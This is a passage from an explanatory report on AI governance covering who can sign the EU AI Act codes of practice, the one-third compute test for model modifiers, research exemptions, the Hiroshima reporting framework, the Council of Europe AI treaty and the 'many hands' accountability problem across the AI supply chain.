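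None of the well-known Chinese developers has signed either. They still have the same legal duties if they supply models in the EU, but their compliance appears to be poor. In August 2026 a research group at Trinity College Dublin looked for the public summaries of training data that the Act requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. Many of the summaries were hard to find, so the group may have missed some.

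### Does the AI Office check that a signatory is a provider?

The Commission's instructions require the signature of someone with authority to bind the company, but they do not require evidence that the company has a model or describe any check for one. The Commission seems to expect companies to classify themselves. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports a spokesperson's view that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether the rules cover their models.

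A company that wrongly claims to be a provider also gains little legal benefit. The code helps providers demonstrate that they have met their duties, and a company that is not a provider has none of those duties. It would gain only the publicity of appearing on a list with Google and OpenAI, which may still be worth having for a small consultancy.

The AI Office looks beyond the list of signatories when it enforces the Act. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. There were 22 signatories, including xAI, so at least nine of the recipients had not signed.

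Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the requests show the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he has seen the process from their side. The requests could expose a company that has classified itself wrongly, but they check compliance with the AI Act and come long after a company has signed the code.

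### When a downstream modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself, so the Commission set out a general rule in its guidelines. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission then gives a numerical test based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

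A company can work through the test as follows:

1. **Is the original a general-purpose model?** The Commission's usual indicator is more than 10²³ operations of training compute, together with an ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even if its training took more.
2. **Is the company independent of the original provider?** The test does not apply to the original provider or to anyone modifying the model on its behalf. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own online service, it may matter who controls the weights.
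3. **What is one third of the original model's training compute?** This is the threshold. If the company cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².
4. **Did the modification use more than that?** If so, the company should normally expect to count as the provider of the modified model once it places that model on the EU market.

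For the last step, the company can estimate its compute by multiplying four numbers: the number of chips it used, the number of seconds they ran, each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. The Commission accepts an estimate that the company believes to be accurate to within 30%.

Suppose the software firm from the earlier housing-benefit example fine-tunes the laboratory's model on old benefit applications. A second firm takes a smaller model and trains it much more heavily on medical texts. Neither original model has systemic risk, so the firms count only the compute that directly updates the models' parameters. The numbers are invented.

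| | Housing-benefit firm | Medical firm |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Threshold (one third) | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Chips | 64 | 512 |
| Training time | 10 days (864,000 seconds) | 20 days (1,728,000 seconds) |
| Maximum speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ per second | 10¹⁵ per second |
| Average share of that speed | 40% | 40% |
| Compute used for the modification | 2.2 × 10²² | 3.5 × 10²³ |
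| Share of the original | 0.7% | 59% |
| Result | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

The housing-benefit firm is the provider of the screening tool it built, but not of a new model. The medical firm is the provider of its modified model if it supplies that model in the EU. The medical firm would remain above the threshold even if its estimate were 30% too high.

The medical firm's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only its modification, not the laboratory's original model. *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes the duty as adding to the original provider's documents. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is also classed as having systemic risk, so the firm must notify the Commission and take on the extra safety and security duties.

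A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose a non-EU laboratory supplies a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use on the EU market. If another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider.

### Weaknesses of the one-third test

The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to very large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the threshold at that time, and said the threshold was designed mainly for the future.

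*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that a company or person that modifies a model may not know how much compute went into the original, and that the underlying standard of "significant change" is vague.

The fallback deals with the missing figure, but it can be much stricter than the ordinary test. If the laboratory in the first example kept its training compute secret and the housing-benefit firm could not estimate it, the threshold would drop from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², about 30 times lower. The firm would still be below the threshold after ten days of training, but after 16 days it would have used 3.5 × 10²² and would count as a provider, even though that is only about 1% of the compute used to train the original model.

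Laboratories have no obvious duty to tell modifiers how much computing power they used to train a model. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission includes computing resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but does not mention them when describing the documents for downstream companies. Modifiers can often roughly estimate the computing power used from a model's published size and amount of training data, but some laboratories publish neither.

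Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which could increase the risk substantially while using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat this as a significant change, since its guidelines describe the one-third test as indicative and call for case-by-case assessment. But in its shorter answers, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. A company that relied on those answers could still be treated as a provider under the guidelines.

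The test also treats identical work differently depending on who does it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that, under the final guidelines, further development by the original provider never creates a new model. If the laboratory had done the medical firm's training, it would only have had to update its existing documents. This difference is defensible because the laboratory already has duties for the model and nobody else needs to take them on.

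The Commission appears not to have revised the test in 2026. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or changes in technology require it, and could amend or withdraw them. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A code with a section for deployers

The code on marking and labelling AI-generated content lets deployers sign without asking them to do a developer's work. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The underlying legal duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

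The first section is for providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They promise to mark the output in a form that computers can read and to make it possible to detect. EU legislators agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the underlying duty. The second section is for deployers, who promise to label two kinds of material for human readers and viewers:

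- deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video
- AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility

Eligibility closely follows these legal duties. However, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, model providers and suppliers of marking or detection technology may also sign the first section, though the duty to mark content does not bind them directly. The Commission admits them because their tools can help system providers comply.

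An organisation signs the section that fits its role, or both sections, but it cannot pick individual commitments within a section. The Commission's list of signatories therefore shows which set of commitments each organisation accepted, unlike Canada's list. National authorities, rather than the AI Office alone, will judge non-signatories' measures, so signing also spares a company from defending its own method separately in several countries.

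The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of the 266, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. Deployers with no provider role therefore make up well over half of the list, but they cannot sign the code for general-purpose models.

Signatories of the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta also signed it, although it objected to the general-purpose code. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council signed both sections. Those that signed only as deployers include the fashion company Bulgari, the energy company Iberdrola, the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania.

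The total is slightly higher than the number of separate organisations that decided to join, because fourteen of the names are local offices of two advertising businesses, McCann and Universal Media. As with the general-purpose code, the Commission describes a signature form but no test of whether each signatory has the role it claims.

The deployer section also covers only deployers whose AI produces deepfakes or public information. The city in the housing-benefit example is a deployer, but its screening tool produces neither, so the city would have a reason to sign only if it also used AI for something like public announcements on housing policy.

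### The AI Pact and the delay for high-risk systems

The AI Pact comes closer to covering the city's use of the screening tool. The Commission created the pact to encourage organisations to prepare for the Act before its duties applied. On 25 September 2024, it announced that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the telecoms company Vodafone, had signed the pact's pledges. Every signatory promised to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk and improve its staff's understanding of AI. Organisations could add further pledges for the systems they developed or deployed.

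These pledges have no legal force and, unlike the two codes, do not give signatories a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. They are closer to the Canadian code in this respect. The Commission said organisations could sign until the Act applied in full, but that date has since changed. It is unclear how active the pact remains.

The Council of the EU gave final approval to the change of dates in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules on high-risk systems, including the duties of those who deploy them, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, they start on 2 August 2028, as the European Commission confirms in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. One postponed duty requires certain deployers to assess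 how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) also gives December 2027 as the date for these assessments and includes banks and insurers among the deployers that must make them.

### What the overlap with the Hiroshima framework means for a deployer

Reporting under version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework may help a deployer with EU law, depending on how much the information covered by the two overlaps. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the framework's questions with the AI Act and the code for general-purpose models.

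Ségerie and Salter (2026) report in *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. That is about 46% of the whole questionnaire, so more than half of the questions match the requirements weakly or not at all. "Partly" could also mean many things, and a company may still have to rewrite an answer that counts as partly aligned.

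Ségerie and Salter conclude that companies can reuse evidence prepared for the EU when they write a Hiroshima report. Signatories of the general-purpose code benefit most, because they have already documented their models, copyright policies and perhaps their safety measures. A deployer cannot sign that code unless it might also become a provider, and is unlikely to have such documentation. The percentages also cover the whole questionnaire, including questions that the OECD does not recommend to deployers. Some of these are about training data, where the overlap with model providers' duties is most obvious.

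Answering the Hiroshima questions may help a deployer prepare for its legal duties. A city that answers them in 2026 would have to write down who is responsible for its benefits tool, how it monitors the tool and what it does when something goes wrong. It could use much of this material when its high-risk duties begin in December 2027. But the Commission has not accepted a Hiroshima report as a way to demonstrate compliance, so the city would still have to show the authorities separately that it met each duty.

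## Are universities, civil society groups and public bodies covered?

The Hiroshima code lists academia, civil society and the public sector among those that may endorse it, but the commitments a body can make depend mostly on whether it builds AI, uses AI built by others, or scrutinises other organisations' AI. The table is based on the open reading of the endorsement sentence, under which an endorser need not develop anything.

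| What the body does | Hiroshima code | Hiroshima reporting framework, version 2.0 | EU code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds advanced AI | May endorse; all eleven actions apply | Reports as a model or application developer | May sign if it is a provider or may become one |
| Uses AI built by others | May endorse; some actions apply | Reports as a deployer | May not sign |
| Scrutinises others' AI | May endorse; little applies except research and standards | Would probably have to choose "Other" | May not sign |

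### A university model: Apertus

Few universities can afford to train a large language model, but ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, have done it with public money. They released Apertus in September 2025 after training it at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of model, the larger with 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,800 languages. The team published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check or repeat the work. A version released in July 2026 also handles images and audio, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*.

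A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the larger model, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 63 times the level at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, but below the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk.

Apertus fits the Hiroshima code less well, because the code covers only "the most advanced" systems. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus* (2025) reports that the larger model scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 of equal size, then a year old, in the makers' own tests of general language understanding. The two universities are the right type of body and have the right role, but their model is probably not capable enough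 for the code to cover it. They could still report to the OECD, whose definition of advanced AI has no capability test.

The makers have not signed the EU's code for general-purpose models. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure form for version 1.5, includes a question on whether the provider is a signatory, and the institute, a partnership of the two universities, ticked "No". The same form links to a document that the institute calls its "Code of Practice", so a hasty reader could think it had signed. The European Commission's list of signatories includes no universities. No organisation based in Switzerland has reported under the Hiroshima framework either, although Swiss organisations are eligible because Switzerland belongs to the OECD.

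Whether a university that gives a model away is a provider under the AI Act depends on whether the release counts as commercial activity. In the form, the institute named itself as the provider and gave 14 July 2026 as the date it placed the model on the EU market. Only providers have to publish this summary, so the institute evidently decided that the Act applied, or that it was safer to assume so, though a court or the Commission could still disagree.

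The universities behind Apertus declined to sign but still published a summary of the model's training data. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin gave the summary for the first version 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, the highest marks among the summaries in its initial research (*Apertus*, 2026). However, a project that already publishes its data has little to lose by describing it. The marks also assess only the summary, so they are not evidence of how safe the model is.

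### Universities as users and as critics

A university that uses AI is in much the same position as a company that does. If it buys a tool to mark exams, it is a deployer under the AI Act and can report as one under version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework. It can also supply AI to its own researchers. The Swiss supercomputing centre is launching a service that gives Swiss academics access to Apertus 1.5, which makes it responsible for uptime, security and misuse even though most of its users are colleagues. Canada's code can cover this kind of work, and three research institutes have signed it.

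The codes contain almost nothing for a university to sign if it only studies other people's AI. The AI Accountability Lab did not need to join a code to grade companies' documents, and the codes contain no commitment for critics to grade fairly. They mention academics mainly as people who benefit from other organisations' promises. The G7, for instance, asks developers in its code to use "independent external testing measures", but a developer can keep that promise by hiring a commercial tester, even if it refuses every university that asks for access.

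### How the law exempts research

The Hiroshima code has no exemption for research and relies instead on its general instruction to match effort to risk. Binding laws are more explicit about research, but they differ on what they exempt.

*Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* describes the limits of the EU AI Act's two research exclusions, which did not clearly help the university in the housing-benefit example. The exclusion for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a team that tries an unfinished exam-marking tool on real pupils cannot rely on it. The exclusion for systems and models made solely for science also covers their output, and it can continue to apply after they are in use, for example when a laboratory runs a small model for years to study how models memorise text. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models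 used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

None of these exemptions depends on the type of organisation, so a company's research laboratory can use them too. A university can lose them, because Recital 25 of the Act, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces, states that a system must comply once it reaches the market "as a result of such research". Under the same recital, an ordinary AI system remains subject to the Act when researchers use it, so a commercial chatbot is not exempt just because a historian drafts papers with it.

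The Act therefore probably did not cover the training of Apertus, but it has applied to the model since its release. The makers could hardly argue that the released model exists only for science, because its licence allows commercial use and a Swiss news outlet and a cantonal government already rely on it.

New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety protocols, exempts some academic institutions. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing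 consortium of New York universities and research institutes, without that limit.

The college exemption thus depends on the type of institution, its location and its activity. It does not cover a university in Boston or Zurich. A New York university that opened a paid chatbot service would presumably lose the exemption for that service. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a university that trains a frontier model for a research project and then posts the weights online. The university could argue that publishing results is part of academic research, but the wording is unclear on this point.

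The question is mostly theoretical for now. New York uses the same compute threshold as California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The larger Apertus model took roughly a sixteenth of that. A large developer must also have annual revenue above $500 million, but this would not exempt the richest universities, which take in several times as much. California has no academic exemption, so a private university there that trained a model above the threshold could have the same duties as a big AI company.

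### Should research be exempt?

The principled case for an exemption, set out in Recital 25, is that the law should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. In practice, a doctoral student's experiment may change every week, and documenting each version as if it were a product would take more time than the experiment. Codes are also meant to encourage safety research, and duties that slow it down work against that aim. A model that stays in a laboratory, without access to outside systems, also has few ways to harm anyone outside it.

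That last reason no longer applies once a model is released. Someone who downloads a university's model can retrain it, remove its safeguards or connect it to other software just as easily as with a company's model, and the university cannot recall the copies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus may invent facts, produce toxic text and show "other unsafe behaviors". They advise deployers to adapt it and test it extensively for the intended use before deploying it. The terms of use for the first version also required users to indemnify the two universities against claims arising from their use of the model. These precautions are sensible for the universities, but they leave the testing and the legal risk with deployers, as a company's terms might.

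The objection is convincing against exempting institutions but much weaker against exempting activities. The EU's rules stop exempting a research model at about the point where outsiders can use it, which leaves little room for a dangerous release under an academic label. New York's wording may leave more room. It is less clear what a small research group should do after a release, because it might not be able to keep all the promises a large company makes. Apertus is reassuring on disclosure, at least, since two universities completed the EU's form better than most companies did.

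### Non-profits that build models

A few civil society organisations train their own models. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the Swiss team that built Apertus, name it among the few developers whose models are fully open. In their own comparison of general language understanding, the institute's 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

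Under most of the definitions, a non-profit like the Allen Institute has the same duties as a company, and the Hiroshima code's actions on testing, security and public reporting make sense for any body that has a model. The narrow reading of the endorsement sentence depends on there being non-profit laboratories, and the Allen Institute is one. As with Apertus, it is doubtful whether its models are advanced enough for the code to cover them.

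Although eligible, it is not on the EU's list of signatories and was not among the 25 organisations that reported in the first Hiroshima round. A small developer that already publishes its data, code and weights may see little point in filling in a transparency questionnaire, though this is a guess.

Most charities that work with AI, such as the homework charity that signed Canada's code, only use it, so they have the same choices as other deployers. Campaign groups and policy institutes are harder to classify because they mainly judge developers and governments. The Hiroshima process has a separate forum that these groups can take part in.

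### The Partners' Community

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the process, including many outside the G7. The Partners' Community followed in February 2025 for companies, international organisations and others. It began with 16 members and had 38 by March 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). The Friends Group had 66 countries and regions at that time.

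According to *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, partners must "support the spirit" of the process and the Friends Group's activities. They do not have to develop AI, promise to carry out the eleven actions or complete the OECD's questionnaire. This suits organisations that would have little to put in a developer's report. Partners include the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, Japan's aid agency, the Canadian research institute Mila and the European non-profit SaferAI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are also partners.

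The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US non-profit that trains people in AI policy and advises governments, joined the Hiroshima AI Process Partners' Community in the first half of 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications included CAIDP in its June list and formally announced that it had joined in October, in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). CAIDP's web page *Hiroshima AI Process* describes the group as "one of the first civil society members".

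Partners take on projects instead of commitments, and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) collected these projects in an action plan in March. SaferAI offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, with academics invited to work on unsolved problems. The UN Development Programme planned to help more than 20 countries with AI strategy. Fayston Preparatory School planned to compare the reporting framework with how schools govern themselves. The plan is entirely voluntary, so partners can drop their projects without breaking any rule.

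### Can a watchdog join and stay independent?

CAIDP's contribution to the action plan is closer to publicity than to oversight, which is awkward for a watchdog. It proposed a web page to "amplify achievements and evolution" of the Hiroshima process, a webinar, and coverage in a newsletter with 77,000 subscribers. The Partners' Community also aims to encourage developers to report under the framework. A watchdog that helps recruit companies has a small stake in the scheme's reputation, and may be slower to call their reports worthless.

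CAIDP has criticised the approach despite being a member. In the June 2025 statement announcing its designation, CAIDP told G7 leaders that "Voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, set red lines for AI that violates human rights, and ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. CAIDP's later web page about the process reprints this criticism alongside the achievements.

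This is decent evidence that a group can join and still argue with governments. It is weaker evidence that a group can argue with companies, because complaining that a code is voluntary does not offend any particular member. A detailed public attack on a fellow partner's report would be stronger evidence.

Endorsing the code would probably compromise a watchdog more than joining the Partners' Community does. A company accused of doing too little could point out that its critic had approved the standard it met. Supporting "the spirit" of a process implies less approval of the text. But a group that refuses all contact may lose the chance to improve the code, since the G7 has said it will keep consulting outsiders as it reviews it. A watchdog can reduce the risk by saying publicly which parts of a code it supports, and by keeping its praise of the text out of its assessments of companies.

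### State-owned developers

Governments also own or fund organisations that train AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, makes the Falcon language models and signed the Seoul commitments. France's CEA, a public research body, pledged to report under the Hiroshima framework. ETH Zurich and EPFL are federal institutions, so they could be classed as public bodies as easily as universities. The classification makes no difference under the Hiroshima code or the AI Act, since both cover either type.

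State ownership weakens one of the checks in the Seoul text, the role of the home government. A private company's home government is an outsider with its own interests, but the Technology Innovation Institute's home government is also its funder and may want the model to succeed. Sharing sensitive details with another trusted party would be a better check in this case, but the text does not require it.

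The institute has not joined the EU's code for general-purpose models, and no organisation based in the United Arab Emirates has reported under the Hiroshima framework. The country belongs to the Friends Group, but membership is not one of the three ways a jurisdiction can qualify under the OECD's reporting rules. A state-owned laboratory can therefore be unable to report even if its government supports the Hiroshima process.

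### Agencies that use AI and agencies that supervise it

The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus for an in-house translation service, so officials can translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The canton is a deployer with more control than most, because it can run and inspect the model itself, and more responsibility, because the model's makers expect deployers to do the final testing. It could report under version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework, as the Paris transport operator RATP has done.

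Other public bodies, such as regulators, auditors and government testing institutes, supervise AI. Like academic critics, they mostly receive what other organisations promise to provide. The G7's code asks organisations to share information about risks and incidents with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". A regulator can receive this information without endorsing the code, and an endorsement could be awkward if the regulator later found that a company which followed the code had broken the law.

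The code also addresses governments, separately from its eleven actions: "States must abide by their obligations under international human rights law". The same sentence adds that private companies' activities "should" be in line with international frameworks on business and human rights. "Must" is a strong word in a voluntary text, but the obligations come from treaties that states have already accepted. The sentence does not explain what those obligations mean for AI or give a benefit applicant a new way to complain about a screening tool.

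### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Only states and the EU can become parties, but companies, civil society and academics took part in the drafting as observers.

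Article 3 requires each party to apply the Convention to what public authorities do with AI and to what private actors do with it on their behalf. If a city hired a software firm to run its housing-benefit screening, the Convention would cover the firm's work as well as the city's. The firm would be an ordinary private actor if it only built a similar tool and put it on the open market.

A party still has to address the risks from ordinary private actors, but it can choose how. It may apply the Convention's principles and obligations to those actors directly, or take "other appropriate measures" that conform with the treaty's object and purpose. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show both choices. Norway and the EU will apply the obligations to private actors, the EU mainly through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen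 other measures but does not specify them in its declaration.

Under the second option, a government might argue that encouraging companies to follow a voluntary code, such as the Hiroshima code, is an appropriate measure. It would have to explain how a code that companies are free to ignore fulfils a binding obligation, which would be difficult if the riskiest companies had not joined.

The Convention has three main exclusions, and they work differently:

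- **National security:** a party is not required to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Defence:** matters of national defence are outside the Convention altogether.
- **Research:** research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

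The AI Act excludes systems that are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who supplies or uses them. A translation tool that serves both an army and a tax office would stay under the Act. Voluntary codes rarely address these uses, and the Hiroshima code does not mention military use.

The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a waiting period of three months. The Dutch Treaty Database records 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the Convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Some coverage announced the rules early. SUD.UA's *Europe Introduces Mandatory Rules for Public Authorities Regarding Artificial Intelligence*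 (2026), a Ukrainian legal news report, appeared in April, when the European Parliament had approved the EU's accession but no party had ratified.

Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed the Convention. The other G7 countries, France, Germany and Italy, belong to the EU, which has also signed. Switzerland signed in March 2025. If it ratifies and the Convention enters into force, Ticino's translation service will be covered as the work of a public authority, whether or not the canton endorses a code. The United Arab Emirates has not signed, so the Convention would place no duty on Abu Dhabi's government for the institute it funds.

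## How do the definitions affect who can be held to account?

An organisation is accountable for its AI when it has to explain its conduct to a body that can question and judge it, and when it may face consequences. This follows a 2007 definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who called such a body a "forum" and included courts, regulators and parliaments. Under this definition, a company that publishes a long report is transparent but not accountable if nobody has the authority to question the report.

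To hold a signatory to its promises, a critic needs to know in which role it signed. Canada's list of signatories does not give their roles, so a critic of a listed bank could not tell whether the bank had broken a promise or never made it.

The definitions also determine which conduct the promise covers. The term "current industry frontier" in the White House commitments is ambiguous, so if a company skips the tests for a new model, it and its critics can disagree about whether it had promised to run them.

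Under EU law, an organisation's role affects who supervises it. The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most deployers. Some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to send an authority the results of their fundamental rights assessments, using a standard template. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027. The Hiroshima reporting framework provides much weaker accountability, since the OECD's Secretariat does not assess the substance of reports and readers cannot demand answers.

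A definition identifies which organisation can face consequences, but the consequences themselves usually come from outside the definition. A company that counts as a provider under the AI Act can be fined, whereas the OECD can at most remove a participant in the Hiroshima framework from a list.

Definitions of incidents matter in the same way. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) devised eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents to escalate and tested them on ten cases, including cyberattacks and psychological harm. They found that such criteria depend on definitions, available data and the rule that triggers action. A gap in a definition carried through to later stages, so a framework could miss some of the incidents it was designed to catch.

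### Gaps and overlaps

Suppose the housing-benefit tool from the earlier example wrongly flags applicants with foreign-sounding names. The city blames the software firm that built the tool. The firm says it tested the tool properly and the fault comes from how the city fills in its records. The laboratory says it makes a general model and cannot test every use. All three could be telling the truth. If the code they signed doesn't make anyone responsible for testing the finished tool on the city's own applicants, each party can say that the duty was another's.

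Canada's code has a gap of roughly this kind, because its fairness measures apply only to developers.

In an overlap, several parties share a duty but may all fail to perform it. Suppose the laboratory, the firm and the city have all promised to tell the authorities about serious faults. The city assumes the firm will report a fault because the firm understands the software. The firm assumes the laboratory will, but the laboratory has heard nothing and assumes there is no fault. The authorities therefore never receive a report, although a regulator can at least criticise all three parties afterwards, which is an advantage over a gap.

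A broad term such as "AI actor" leaves few organisations out but gives many of them the same duty. Narrow roles divide the work more clearly but are more likely to leave an organisation out. One way to address both problems is to give a single party the duty and require the others to help. The AI Act does this when a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The customer becomes the provider, and the original maker has to cooperate.

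### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this problem in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected simply blaming the person at the top, which can be unfair if that person had little control over what happened, or blaming the whole group, which lets each member escape responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

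The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, poor engineering and the manufacturer's slow response all contributed. Nissenbaum called for clear standards of care, which would help outsiders distinguish negligence from bad luck, and for strict liability, which would make producers pay for harm from their software even without proof of fault.

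Thompson's question about ignorance is particularly useful for AI, because a deployer may know little about the model it uses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, identify this as a weakness in the AI Act. The Act assumes that companies later in the value chain can manage risks using what earlier ones tell them. In practice, the information may be late or lack detail, and the deployer may have no technical means of monitoring or overriding an agent. A city in this position has a partial excuse when its tool goes wrong, but a weaker one if it never asked the supplier how the tool worked.

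Some companies in the chain have no role under the Act. AI agents rely on tools that other firms build and maintain, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that those firms are neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information with the makers of high-risk systems. The problem is worse when agents from several companies interact, because no single company has all the information about what happened. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information already produced under the Act.

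Developers lack information too. A laboratory may understand its model's dangers better than anyone, but Wang notes that it does not always know a customer's contracts, local regulations or procedures for approving decisions. Wang therefore warns of "authority without consequence" if the laboratory decides what an AI system may do inside someone else's organisation. Wang is right that laboratories can lack this context, but giving the deployer the final say works only if the deployer can find out what it needs to know about the model, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it can.

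The AI supply chain is in one respect a harder case than Thompson's. His officials worked for one government, so an inquiry could in principle question all of them and read their files. A laboratory, a software firm and a city are separate organisations, and the companies can withhold information as trade secrets. But the contracts between these organisations provide a written record of who agreed to do what.

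The people affected can do little about this under the AI Act, which gives them no right to sue. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the AI Office and national authorities are responsible for almost all supervision under the Act. The people affected may be able to use other EU laws.

### Many hands inside one company

A company is also made up of many people, so identifying the provider does not settle who within it should have acted. The EU's code for general-purpose models addresses this in its safety and security chapter. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published in October, interprets the relevant commitment. A signatory must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk:

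- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and checking on their work.
- **Assurance** means giving the company's supervisors an independent view of whether the measures are adequate.

The company has to describe in its safety framework how it divides up these responsibilities. It also has to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, because a manager with no budget for a duty has a good excuse for not performing it. The report recommends priorities and provides a checklist for dividing up the responsibilities.

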